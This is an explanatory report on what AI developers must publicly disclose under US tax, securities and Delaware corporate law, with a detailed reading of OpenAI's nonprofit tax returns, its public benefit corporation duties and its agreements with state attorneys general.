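# What AI developers must disclose to the public because of their legal form

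## Who is owed information about a company, and where it can be read

AI developers, the organisations that build large AI models, choose to publish a great deal, including research papers, test results and descriptions of each new model. The law also requires them to publish some things. Most of these requirements come from tax law, company law and securities law (the rules on selling shares and other investments) rather than from laws about AI, and they vary with the organisation's legal form. A charity, a company listed on a stock exchange and a start-up owned by its founders and a few investment funds may train very similar models, yet an outsider can obtain hundreds of pages about one of them and hardly a page about another.

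Legal form matters so much because the United States, where most of these developers are based, has no general rule that companies must publish their accounts. An organisation must disclose information when it accepts a legal benefit that comes with conditions, such as tax exemption or the right to sell shares to the public. An organisation that accepts no such benefit can keep its finances and contracts private, even if it has billions of dollars in revenue. Newer AI laws add disclosure duties that apply regardless of legal form.

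### Five legal forms

Five forms cover nearly all the large developers, each with its own trigger for disclosure.

- A nonprofit has no stockholders and pays out no profits. Tax exemption is the trigger: in return for it, the organisation files an annual return, Form 990, with the tax authority and must show it to anyone who asks.
- A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that directors must balance against stockholders' returns. That promise is the trigger, and a Delaware PBC owes its stockholders a periodic account of progress, the benefit statement.
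- A listed company has shares that trade on a public exchange. Selling shares to the public is the trigger, and the company must then report regularly through the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).
- A foreign subsidiary is a company in one country with a parent in another. In Britain and other European countries the trigger is limited liability, the rule that owners do not answer for a company's debts beyond what they put in. The subsidiary files accounts in a public register, which in Britain is Companies House.
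- An ordinary private company has no listing, no SEC registration and no charter promise. Almost nothing triggers disclosure, though anyone can buy a copy of its certificate of incorporation, the founding document, from the state.

Developers often combine legal forms and must then meet the disclosure duties of each. OpenAI is a nonprofit that controls a PBC. Anthropic is both a PBC and a listed company. Each duty still applies to a single legal entity, so a British subsidiary's accounts cover only that subsidiary, not the worldwide group.

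The SEC's *Public Companies*, a guide for investors, counts a company as public once it has reporting obligations. The three main ways to acquire these are selling securities in a public offering, reaching a certain number of investors, and registering voluntarily. A private company can also take them on by merging with a public shell company, which has little or no business of its own. A start-up with enough investors could therefore have to file reports without ever having held an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public.

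### Regulators, stockholders and the public

A duty to disclose is a duty to somebody in particular, and often not to the public.

Companies give some information to regulators but not to the public. In June 2026, OpenAI sent the SEC a draft of the document that a company needs before an IPO. The public could not read the draft but learned of it from a short notice, *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), in which OpenAI said it expected the news to leak. State officials can also receive such information. Before OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it spent nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

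Other information goes to stockholders, including the Delaware benefit statement and the accounts that private companies commonly send to their investors under contract. An employee who owns shares may have a right to such a document even though a journalist, a customer or a researcher has none.

Only the remaining documents are open to everyone. These include Form 990, accounts at Companies House, and the reports of listed companies, which the SEC publishes for free on its EDGAR website.

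Stockholders have much less of an information advantage over the public when a company is listed. An SEC rule called Regulation FD, for "fair disclosure", generally bars a listed company from giving material information to securities professionals without giving it to the public at the same time. A private company, by contrast, can brief a large investor without informing anyone else.

Someone who wants to rely on any of these documents needs to know what it discloses, who can see it, how late it appears, and who checks it. The answers vary independently, so a document may be public but two years old, prompt but unaudited, or carefully audited but visible only to stockholders.

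### The main SEC documents

Companies that sell shares to the public have the fullest public record. It begins with a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, which the company files before its first sale. The S-1 includes a prospectus, which describes the company and the offer to potential buyers.

A company can first submit the S-1 as a draft that only SEC staff see. According to the law firm Fried Frank (2025), the SEC began to accept non-public drafts in 2012 from "emerging growth companies", a category that Congress had created for smaller businesses. It extended the practice to every company planning an IPO in 2017 and widened the accommodations again in March 2025. Under the 2017 policy, the SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded*, a company must publicly file the registration statement and its earlier drafts at least 15 days before any road show, the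 meetings at which it pitches the shares to investors. If it holds no road show, it must file them at least 15 days before the date on which it wants the registration to take effect.

The delay between draft and publication therefore depends mostly on the company. SpaceX, the rocket company that had acquired the AI developer xAI, submitted its filing confidentially on 1 April 2026 and made it public seven weeks later, on 20 May, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). OpenAI submitted its draft to the SEC about six months ago and has not gone ahead with an offering. It may never have to publish the draft, because a company's drafts and correspondence with the SEC can remain private if it abandons its IPO, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S. SEC Expands Accommodations for Confidential Draft Registration Statements*.

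A public company must file an annual report on Form 10-K, which the SEC's *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q* explains item by item. The report describes the company's business, its competitors, the regulations that apply to it, significant lawsuits and the pay of top executives. It also includes management's discussion of the results and of any known trends or uncertainties that could materially affect them. The exhibits include material contracts and a list of subsidiaries, which often help readers work out which part of a group does what.

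The risk factors, which name things that could harm the company or its investors, usually come closest to discussing AI safety. The SEC observes that this section in practice focuses on the risks themselves, not on how the company addresses them. A reader may therefore learn that a model could cause harm, but nothing about the tests the company ran to prevent it.

A company files a shorter report on Form 10-Q after each of the first three quarters of its financial year. The report is due 40 or 45 days after the quarter ends, depending on the company's filing status. If the company's financial year is the calendar year, an event on 2 January may not appear in a periodic report until the middle of May.

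That wait could grow, because on 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies replace their three quarterly reports with a single half-year report on a new Form 10-S. Cohen, Downes and colleagues, lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell, explain in *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026) that the new form would have the same contents and the same 40- or 45-day deadline as the quarterly Form 10-Q. The event of 2 January could then wait until the middle of August. Cohen and colleagues expect many companies that switch to keep releasing material financial results every quarter, at least at first, but those releases need not include everything in a 10-Q, such as updates on lawsuits and risk factors. The rule was still a proposal in late November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) reported that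 a group of Wharton professors think the SEC overstates the benefits and understates the harms.

A company must report certain events before its next periodic report by filing a current report on Form 8-K, in most cases within four business days. The SEC's *How to Read an 8-K* lists many of these events, including bankruptcy, a major acquisition, a change of auditor, the departure of a chief executive and a material agreement outside the ordinary course of business. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's policies or practices, the company must briefly describe the disagreement, which could matter at an AI developer whose board is divided over safety. Item 8.01 allows, but does not require, a company to report events that no other item covers if it believes they are important.

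A company sends its stockholders a proxy statement before a vote, for instance on directors or a merger, and the statement is also public. It typically comes a month or two after the 10-K and often contains the information on executive pay and on dealings between the company and its directors. In November 2026 the SEC proposed requiring companies to detail the pay of fewer senior officers and disclose fewer perks, according to Law360's *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures*.

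An independent accountant audits the yearly financial statements in the 10-K. The quarterly statements are unaudited, although an auditor gives them a lighter review. The chief executive and the chief financial officer must personally certify both the annual and quarterly reports. SEC staff must review every public company's financial statements at least once every three years, and they can send the company comments where a disclosure looks deficient. But the SEC does not vouch for the accuracy of any filing. The audit covers the financial statements, so if a 10-K describes how carefully the company tests its models, no auditor has tested the models to check that description. The legal ban on materially false or misleading statements restrains what the company can say there.

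### What "material" means

Much of this system depends on what counts as "material". Roughly, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The legal test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976).

National Industries had bought 34 per cent of TSC Industries and placed five of its nominees on TSC's board. The board then approved a plan to sell all of TSC's assets to National, and the two companies sent stockholders a joint proxy statement recommending it. Northway, a TSC stockholder, sued, arguing that the statement omitted facts about how far National already controlled TSC and how good the terms were. The appeals court sided with Northway on those omissions. It defined material facts broadly, as all those that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important.

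The Supreme Court found that standard too loose. It held that a missing fact counts as material only if a reasonable shareholder would, with "substantial likelihood", see it as important to the vote. Northway had to show a substantial likelihood that the fact would have carried real weight in a reasonable shareholder's deliberations, but not that it would have changed anyone's vote. The Court concluded that none of the omissions met this test so plainly that Northway could win without a trial. It reasoned that if the threshold were too low, managers afraid of lawsuits might bury shareholders under trivial information.

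The SEC uses a very similar description for the information that Form 8-K requires, but refers to a decision to invest instead of a vote. This has two consequences for anyone interested in AI safety.

Under the materiality test, harm to users or bystanders is material when a reasonable investor would consider it important, perhaps because of lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. The same incident could therefore be material at a company that depends on selling one family of models but not at a conglomerate that earns most of its money from advertising.

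Materiality alone does not create a duty to publish. A company may lawfully withhold a material fact unless a form or rule requires its disclosure or the omission would make the company's other statements misleading. The company also may not make materially false statements.

### The developers' legal forms in December 2026

| Developer | Legal form | What triggers disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit, in control of OpenAI Group PBC | Tax exemption |
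| OpenAI Group PBC | PBC and private company | Charter promise |
| Anthropic PBC | PBC and, since November 2026, listed company | Charter promise; sale of shares to the public |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a listed company since June 2026 | SpaceX's sale of shares to the public |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, a listed company, with a British subsidiary | Alphabet's listing; limited liability in Britain |
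| Meta | Listed company with its AI work in-house | Sale of shares to the public |
| Private start-ups | Mostly ordinary private companies | Almost nothing |

Several of these entries are recent. Anthropic has been listed for only weeks. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, the largest IPO in history according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). xAI merged with the social network X and then became part of SpaceX, so its disclosures now come from SpaceX, which also launches rockets and sells satellite internet.

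OpenAI has two rows because its two legal entities have different duties. The Foundation appoints every member of OpenAI Group's board and can replace directors at any time. That power comes from special voting and governance rights, not from its shareholding, which was 26 per cent when the restructuring closed in October 2025. Microsoft then held roughly 27 per cent, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47. Microsoft is a listed company, so its filings make some information about OpenAI public.

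OpenAI Group's entry may be the next to change. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). In early November its president, Greg Brockman, told a conference that the company expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Until it files an S-1 publicly, the company has no 10-K, 10-Q or 8-K of its own for outsiders to read.

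## OpenAI's nonprofit: the annual tax return anyone can read

OpenAI Group has not made any stock market filings yet, but the nonprofit that controls it has filed a public tax return for every year since 2016. The nonprofit was called OpenAI, Inc. until 28 October 2025, when it became the OpenAI Foundation. It files the annual return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. The return covers the nonprofit in detail but gives almost no information about the companies below it, which do nearly all of OpenAI's work on AI.

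### What the law obliges the Foundation to show

Section 6104 of the US tax code lets anyone inspect a charity's annual returns and its application for tax exemption, Form 1023, without giving a reason. They can also inspect the application's supporting papers, the IRS's letters about it, and any Form 990-T, on which a charity reports income from business unrelated to its purpose. A charity must normally show the documents the same day to someone who visits its office, and must send copies within 30 days to someone who writes, though it can charge a reasonable copying fee. It doesn't have to send copies if it posts the documents online.

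A charity must let the public inspect each return for three years from the filing deadline, including any extension, or from the filing date, whichever is later. In December 2026, a charity that always files in mid-November after an extension would have to show its returns for 2023, 2024 and 2025. The application for tax exemption has no time limit, so OpenAI must still show its original one.

The main thing a charity can withhold is its donors' identities. Public charities, including the Foundation, may remove donors' names and addresses before showing anyone a return.

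Section 6104 does not require a charity to post its return on its own website. Charity Navigator, which rates US charities, reports on its page *Openai Inc* that OpenAI does not post its return there. Most readers will find the returns more easily in a free database that the news organisation ProPublica builds from IRS data. ProPublica's *Openai Inc* page goes back to the return for 2016, though the law requires only three years of returns.

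OpenAI does not have to let the public inspect several documents that would reveal more about who holds power there, including its current bylaws, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements. A charity only has to state on Form 990 whether and how it makes these available. For years OpenAI wrote that it would provide them on request. When Wired asked for them, OpenAI said its policy had changed and provided only a limited financial statement. Wired reported this in January 2024, two months after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Altman.

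OpenAI had promised to share its governing documents, and the tax code did not stop it from withdrawing that promise. The law still requires it to show its returns and exemption application. The public can also see the original articles and bylaws if they accompanied the application, because they then count as supporting papers, and can buy copies of the certificate of incorporation from Delaware. OpenAI's entire answer about the other documents in its 2024 return is "No documents available to the public except as required by law."

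### The finances for 2024

OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 is the latest on ProPublica's page. Altman signed it under penalty of perjury on 17 November 2025. Its main figures add up exactly.

| | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Net assets at the start of the year | $21,132,340 |
| Plus revenue | $691,271 |
| Minus expenses | $7,775,308 |
| Net assets at the end of the year | $14,048,303 |

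Subtracting the liabilities of $616,733 on the balance sheet from the assets of $14,665,036 gives the same result. Almost all the revenue was investment income, and only $4,433 came from donations. Grants made up $7.61 million of the expenses. The nonprofit spent $75,163 on accounting and $14,076 on pay and payroll tax.

This agreement shows that the arithmetic is right, but it is weak evidence that the underlying figures are. An independent accountant compiled or reviewed the financial statements but did not audit them. In a compilation, the accountant puts management's figures into the proper format without testing them. A review adds questions and some analysis but is much less thorough than an audit. California requires an audit of charities with at least $2 million in yearly revenue, and OpenAI's nonprofit was below that threshold in 2024. Charity Navigator's full marks to OpenAI for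 "financial statements" therefore do not mean the statements were audited.

The balance sheet also reports no investments, although the nonprofit controlled one of the most valuable private companies in the world. The assets it lists are almost entirely cash, at $14.1 million. OpenAI explained in a note that the nonprofit held a small investment interest in its for-profit subsidiaries and a right to all profits above the caps on what investors and employees could receive. The subsidiaries allocated the nonprofit no income or loss in 2024. The return does not include the subsidiaries' sales, computing costs or spending on safety.

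The returns used to show much more, because until 2019 the nonprofit employed OpenAI's researchers and paid for their work. Then it created a for-profit subsidiary, and most of the spending moved there. The figures in the table come from ProPublica. The last column gives the highest pay anyone received from the nonprofit itself.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end | Highest pay |
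|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | $2.6 million | $1,900,000 |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | $7.1 million | $748,908 |
| 2018 | $50.0 million | $51.5 million | $2.2 million | $541,667 |
| 2019 | $31.9 million | $3.3 million | $30.8 million | $286,073 |
| 2020 | $3.5 million | $13.0 million | $21.3 million | $200,000 |
| 2021 | $0.01 million | $1.4 million | $19.9 million | $196,272 |
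| 2022 | $0.04 million | $1.3 million | $18.6 million | $120,000 |
| 2023 | $5.4 million | $2.9 million | $21.1 million | $50,000 |
| 2024 | $0.7 million | $7.8 million | $14.0 million | $12,933 |

The nonprofit spent $91.5 million in its first three full years and only $29.6 million in the next six, while OpenAI as a whole grew enormously. The nonprofit had to let anyone inspect its tax returns throughout this period, but OpenAI had moved its work into companies that have no such duty.

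The yearly figures reconcile in the same way as those for 2024, except in 2018, when net assets fell by about $3.4 million more than the year's deficit. Form 990 has separate lines for other changes in net assets, such as corrections to earlier years, so a reader would need the full 2018 return to find the reason.

### Grants and claimed achievements

Schedule I, an attachment to the return, lists each organisation in the United States that received more than $5,000 from the nonprofit, with the amount and purpose. For 2024 it lists 22 grants totalling $7,610,333, which matches the figure on the main form.

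Fourteen of these, worth $4.93 million in total, were grants for "Superalignment", OpenAI's name for research into controlling AI systems more capable than people. Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley received the most, $950,000 each. Another $1 million went to an AI Safety Fund and $333,333 to the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. By these descriptions, about 82 per cent of the grant money went to AI safety. Few other documents about an AI developer list payments to outside safety researchers in such detail, but the schedule leaves out what OpenAI's companies spent on their own safety work.

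The return's account of the year's achievements is easier to misread, because it covers OpenAI's for-profit companies as well as the nonprofit. OpenAI reported a single programme, costing $7.67 million, and described its grants in general terms. It then listed achievements of the companies, including the video model Sora, free access to the model o1-mini and a partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory. The $7.67 million is what the nonprofit spent, nearly all of it on grants, and does not reflect the cost of the companies' products. The return also describes the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI formed in May 2024 to oversee safety in developing and releasing models. The committee spent 90 days on recommendations in five areas, and OpenAI wrote that the nonprofit and its related companies had adopted them. The return does not include the recommendations or any evidence of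 how OpenAI carried them out.

### Pay

A charity must list its directors and officers on Form 990, along with their pay from the charity and from related organisations. The pay from related organisations makes the return useful here, because the nonprofit itself paid only one of the twelve people on the 2024 list, who was both its treasurer and secretary.

Altman received $65,638 from a related company, plus an estimated $48,036 in other compensation. OpenAI reported that he worked five hours a week for the nonprofit and 35 for related organisations. The eight directors it counted as independent received about $971,000 in total, also from related companies. A year earlier, the outside directors on the list had received nothing. Under the form's definition, directors can receive reasonable fees for serving and still count as independent, but this money came from the business they were supposed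 to oversee on the charity's behalf.

Cash may be a small part of what OpenAI's leaders received. OpenAI disclosed that three people on the list took part in an equity-based arrangement, in which a related company issued them "profits interests", or rights to a share of its future profits. Schedule J, the attachment on pay, requires a charity to name the people in such an arrangement and give the applicable amounts. OpenAI gave neither names nor amounts, and wrote only that the interests had a liquidation value of $0 when the company granted them. They could have become very valuable since, so readers cannot tell from the return how much OpenAI's leaders stood to gain from its commercial success.

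### Lobbying

Schedule C covers political campaigns and lobbying. OpenAI's nonprofit had to attach it for 2024 because it had chosen to have its lobbying limit based on its spending. For a charity of its size, the untaxed allowance was $225,000 plus 5 per cent of spending above $1.5 million, which came to $538,765. Up to a quarter of that could go on appeals to the general public.

On its return for 2024, OpenAI's nonprofit left the lines for lobbying expenditure blank and elsewhere entered zero for payments to lobbyists. These entries don't cover OpenAI's for-profit companies, whose lobbying would appear in the separate reports that lobbyists file with Congress.

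### Related companies and governance

Schedule R lists 13 companies related to the nonprofit. The nonprofit directly controlled OpenAI GP LLC, which sat above three partnerships and nine corporations, including subsidiaries in Ireland, Britain, France, Japan and Singapore. The list is most useful for searching other registers, because it gives the exact names under which a reader can look for accounts in Dublin or London.

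Schedule R of the return, which covers related organizations, gives hardly any financial information. The columns for income, assets and percentage ownership are empty. OpenAI reported that related companies performed services for the nonprofit, shared facilities or other assets with it and reimbursed some of its expenses, but the table for the amounts is also empty. The form's reporting thresholds may allow this.

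The form also includes questions about governance, mostly yes-or-no. At the end of 2024, the nonprofit had nine voting directors, a whistleblower policy and a conflict-of-interest policy under which directors file yearly disclosures, which are private. The directors are elected by the nonprofit's legal members, who are the directors themselves, so no outside group can vote them out. This makes the public record more important as a check on them.

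The yes-or-no answers on the return can mislead readers who skip the explanatory notes at the back. OpenAI answered "Yes" when asked whether the nonprofit followed a written policy for evaluating joint ventures and protecting its tax exemption. But in the notes, it wrote that the nonprofit had no written joint venture policy for its for-profit subsidiaries. It listed other safeguards instead, including keeping control of the subsidiaries and requiring their governing documents to put charitable purposes ahead of maximum profit.

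In the same notes, OpenAI should explain any significant change to its governing documents since the previous return. It restructured in October 2025, during that period, but explained only its change of name.

### What outsiders have found by comparing the papers

OpenAI has to describe its mission in its return every year, so readers have been able to learn more by comparing the wording across years than they could from a single return.

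In its return for 2016, OpenAI described its goal as advancing digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, without needing to make a financial return. It also said it wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly, but soon removed that passage. By the return for 2023, its mission was to build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity", still unconstrained by a need for financial return. In the 2024 return, OpenAI dropped both "safely" and the words about financial return, and gave its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks, "benefits all of humanity". Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who studies nonprofit accountability, drew attention to the change in The Conversation in early 2026.

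The missing word is poor evidence that OpenAI stopped caring about safety in 2024. The new mission line is nearly the same as one in OpenAI's public charter, a statement of principles from 2018, so OpenAI may simply have brought the tax return into line. The older wording also remains elsewhere in the 2024 return, where OpenAI says it created its safety committee because of the importance of AI that "safely benefits humanity". And the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not the mission line, sets its legal purpose. The edit does show that OpenAI has dropped two commitments from the description of itself that it signs for the government every year.

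Readers can make a longer comparison using OpenAI's original application for tax exemption, which remains public even if OpenAI changes its policies. In that application, OpenAI told the IRS that it expected no joint venture with a for-profit company. In its 2024 return, it answered "Yes" to a question about whether the nonprofit had taken part in a joint venture or similar arrangement with a taxable entity. An application describes a charity's plans, which the charity can legally change.

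The lists of directors also show signs of past disputes. The 2018 list records Elon Musk's resignation, apparently on 21 February. The 2023 list includes Emmett Shear, who was chief executive for a few days during the crisis over Altman's dismissal, and gives his pay as $3,720. With an extension, that return was not due until a year after the crisis.

OpenAI listed California and Delaware as states where it must file a copy of the return. California's attorney general keeps a public register of charities, and the copy there can include attachments or explanatory notes that are missing from the federal version. Outsiders found this with OpenAI's return, so it is worth comparing the two copies.

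### The delay, and the return for 2025

A charity whose financial year is the calendar year must file its return by mid-May, but it can get six more months by asking. OpenAI's extended deadline for its 2024 return, 15 November 2025, fell on a Saturday, so it moved to Monday 17 November, the day Altman signed. A payment made in January 2024 could therefore stay out of public view for more than 22 months.

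The delay matters more as the Foundation gives away larger sums. In March 2026 it pledged $1 billion in grants, partly to soften the effects of AI on jobs (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion*). The return covering that year's grants may not arrive until November 2027. Until then, outsiders mostly have to rely on announcements by the Foundation and its grantees.

The Foundation's return for 2025 was due in mid-November 2026, and the press was reporting its contents by 4 December. The Foundation valued its assets at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news item whose headline calls the Foundation the largest US charity by assets. The $167 billion figure is more than 11,000 times the total in the return for 2024. Anyone can now ask the Foundation for a copy of the 2025 return without waiting for a database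 to add it.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides the total into $140.2 billion of equity in the for-profit business and $26.8 billion of rights to its shares. The rights are probably the warrant the Foundation received in the restructuring, which gives it more shares if the company's value rises far enough. If the Foundation still held 26 per cent of OpenAI Group, the whole company would be worth about $540 billion, based on the equity figure.

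Most of the jump came from the restructuring, which replaced a claim on profits above a cap with ordinary shares. The $14.7 million in the 2024 return was never a good measure of what the nonprofit's position was worth. The new figure is far more informative, but it is less certain than a cash balance because OpenAI Group's shares do not trade on an exchange and someone had to estimate their price.

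The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. This matches what it had announced a year earlier. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reported 208 recipients. The grants were more than five times the 2024 total, but equal to about 0.025 per cent of the Foundation's year-end assets.

### If the Foundation were a private foundation

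US tax law divides charities into public charities, which usually draw broad support, and private foundations, which often depend on one donor or family and face stricter rules. The tax scholar Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* why the Foundation still qualifies as a public charity, though its name and wealth led some commentators to think it had become a private foundation.

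Schedule A of the 2024 return shows how the nonprofit passed the usual test, which requires at least a third of a charity's support over five years to come from the public or from government. OpenAI counted $7.69 million of its $8.87 million in total support from 2020 to 2024 as public support, or 86.75 per cent. The test measures money coming in, not assets, so a rise in the value of the Foundation's shares does not affect the result.

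The calculation also offers a clue about OpenAI's larger donors. Gifts from any one person count as public support only up to 2 per cent of the five-year total, here about $177,000. The cap does not apply to gifts from government bodies or other publicly supported charities. OpenAI subtracted nothing for gifts above the cap. If it applied the rule correctly, any larger donation came from a government body or another public charity. Such charities include the funds through which wealthy people often give anonymously.

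Nearly two-thirds of the public support came from donations made in 2023. Those donations will drop out of the five-year period with the return for 2028, which could make the test harder to pass. The Foundation would then need new donations or another basis for its status.

As a private foundation, it would file Form 990-PF, which would disclose more in several respects:

- It could no longer withhold the names of its substantial donors.
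- It would have to report the market value of its assets every year, beside their value in its books.
- It would have to list grants that it had approved but not yet paid, so large pledges would show up sooner.

The change would affect the Foundation's spending and shareholdings as well as its paperwork. A private foundation must generally distribute about 5 per cent of its investment assets each year. With $167 billion in assets, the Foundation would have to distribute over $8 billion, roughly 200 times what it granted in 2025, unless it could show that its OpenAI shares directly served its charitable purpose and did not count as an investment. Another rule generally limits a private foundation and its insiders to 20 per cent of a company's voting stock. The Foundation's stake in OpenAI Group after the restructuring exceeds that limit, so it might have to sell shares in the company it exists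 to control. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that other nonprofits are watching the outcome because the Foundation could set a precedent for a new kind of corporate philanthropy.

Readers would also lose some information. Form 990-PF has no equivalent of Schedule R's full list of related companies, and it has fewer questions about governance. It covers what a foundation pays its directors, but not what they receive from related companies. On the 2024 figures, it would have shown zero pay for Altman and all eight independent directors.

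## OpenAI's for-profit company: a benefit statement for stockholders only

The nonprofit's Form 990 leaves out the finances of OpenAI Group PBC, and the company owes its benefit statement only to its stockholders. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware also obtained a promise of a public report. Outsiders still depend on leaks and filings by OpenAI's investors for financial figures.

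### What section 366 requires

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' returns, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit.

Section 366 requires the company to send its stockholders a benefit statement at least every two years. The statement has four required elements:

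- the objectives the board has set for promoting the public benefit and the interests of those affected
- the standards the board has adopted to measure progress
- objective facts, based on those standards, about the company's success in meeting the objectives
- an assessment of that success.

Suppose a PBC exists to provide clean water. Its board might aim to supply 100,000 homes, count only homes whose water passes a state test, report that 80,000 homes qualified, and conclude that the company fell short. But the board chooses both the objective and the standard, so it could instead pick a target that the company had already reached. The statement must include objective facts, so it cannot consist only of good intentions, but the board does not have to measure what matters most.

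The statement does not have to include financial accounts, and no auditor has to check it. A company's certificate or bylaws may require it to report more often, publish the statement, or use an outside standard or certification, but the law does not. Section 366 sets no penalty for a company that sends its statement late or not at all.

Stockholders can sue the directors for neglecting the balancing duty only if together they own at least 2 per cent of the shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough when that is less than 2 per cent. The threshold applies only to these suits, so a smaller stockholder could probably still ask a court to order the company to provide a missing benefit statement.

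Directors have wide discretion in balancing these interests. A decision meets the legal test if it is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and not so unreasonable that nobody of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it.

### States that require a public report

When Delaware created its public benefit corporation in 2013, it required only a statement to stockholders every two years, while other states typically required such companies to publish a report every year, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013). The paper also described third-party certification as mandatory elsewhere, which overstates the usual rule. The model law that most of those states followed requires a company to assess itself against an independent body's standard, but nobody has to certify the result.

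Haskell Murray, a law professor at Belmont University, looked for the public reports of about 100 benefit corporations for *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015) and found that fewer than one in ten had complied with the duty to publish. The study is poor evidence of how a company with OpenAI's lawyers would behave, because it covers the first years of a new legal form, when many of the companies were small and may not have known about the duty. But it does show that a duty to publish achieves little if nobody enforces it. Minnesota requires companies to file their reports with the state and revokes the benefit status of those that do not.

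Researchers cannot do a similar count for Delaware using public documents, because when they find no statement from a PBC, they cannot tell whether the company ignored the law or sent the statement only to its stockholders.

### Arguments for and against Delaware's rule

The main argument for Delaware's rule is that the statement goes to the people who can act on it. Stockholders can sue over the balancing duty and usually elect the directors. Members of the public can do neither, and under the statute directors owe them no duty merely because they have an interest in the public benefit. Privacy may also make the statement more candid. A company that publishes its failures gives material to competitors and opposing lawyers, so a public report may become promotional. A company that wants to publish can still bind itself to do so.

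The people the company is supposed to benefit never see the statement. The stockholders who see it have a financial interest that may conflict with the public benefit. An article in Tech Policy Press, written before OpenAI restructured, pointed out that Delaware law lets a PBC's board choose profit over purpose, even if a nonprofit picked the directors. Because the board has so much discretion, information is one of the few checks left on it. The argument that private statements are more candid is weak, because no outsider can test it. Employees, journalists and researchers could compare a public report with what they already know.

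### OpenAI Group's first statement

Delaware approved OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation on 28 October 2025, according to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, a post on a company-formation firm's blog. If the two years run from that date, the first benefit statement is due by late October 2027. Section 366 did not apply to OpenAI's earlier for-profit, which was a limited liability company.

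The recipients will include the OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft, other investors, and current and former employees who hold shares. Their percentages have changed since the restructuring because OpenAI raised another $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If that valuation includes the new money, the new investors bought about 14 per cent of the company, and a holder of 26 per cent who bought none of the new shares would have fallen to about 22 per cent.

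The Foundation is an unusual stockholder because its purpose is the same public benefit that the statement has to cover. In principle, that answers much of the objection to Delaware's rule. But *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical scorecard from campaigners, reports that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. Most of the Foundation's directors would therefore receive a statement about objectives they had set themselves.

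OpenAI Group's certificate adopts the Foundation's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, but this benefit is hard to measure. A board could track it through the number of people using ChatGPT, the results of safety tests, or the money the Foundation gives away, and these measures would lead to very different conclusions. Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts professor who noticed the change in the nonprofit's stated mission, told Fortune (2026) that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety because neither organisation's mission explicitly mentions it.

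OpenAI says its PBC must advance its mission and consider the interests of all stakeholders. The general law requires directors only to balance the mission against other interests. But on safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's certificate forbids its directors to consider anything except the mission.

Few stockholders could sue over the balancing duty, because plaintiffs must hold at least 2 per cent of the company, worth about $17 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If OpenAI Group listed on a national exchange, the threshold would fall to $2 million, which some employees could meet alone. An initial public offering would therefore let thousands more people challenge the board, and would also make the company's accounts public.

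The certificate is public, so anyone can check whether it requires the company to publish the benefit statement. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition of lawyers and former OpenAI staff, cites the certificate for several of OpenAI's commitments, but traces the company's duty to report publicly only to its agreements with the attorneys general. This suggests that the certificate contains no such duty.

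### The agreements with the attorneys general

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities on behalf of the public, could have gone to court to stop OpenAI's restructuring. Each set conditions for not objecting.

California set its conditions in a signed contract, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Its seventeenth paragraph requires OpenAI Group to "provide fully public reports at least annually that demonstrate its progress toward its mission". Delaware set its conditions in a Statement of No Objection. The summary in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) does not mention a public report, but Not For Private Gain (2026) found a matching requirement in the fifteenth paragraph of the full statement.

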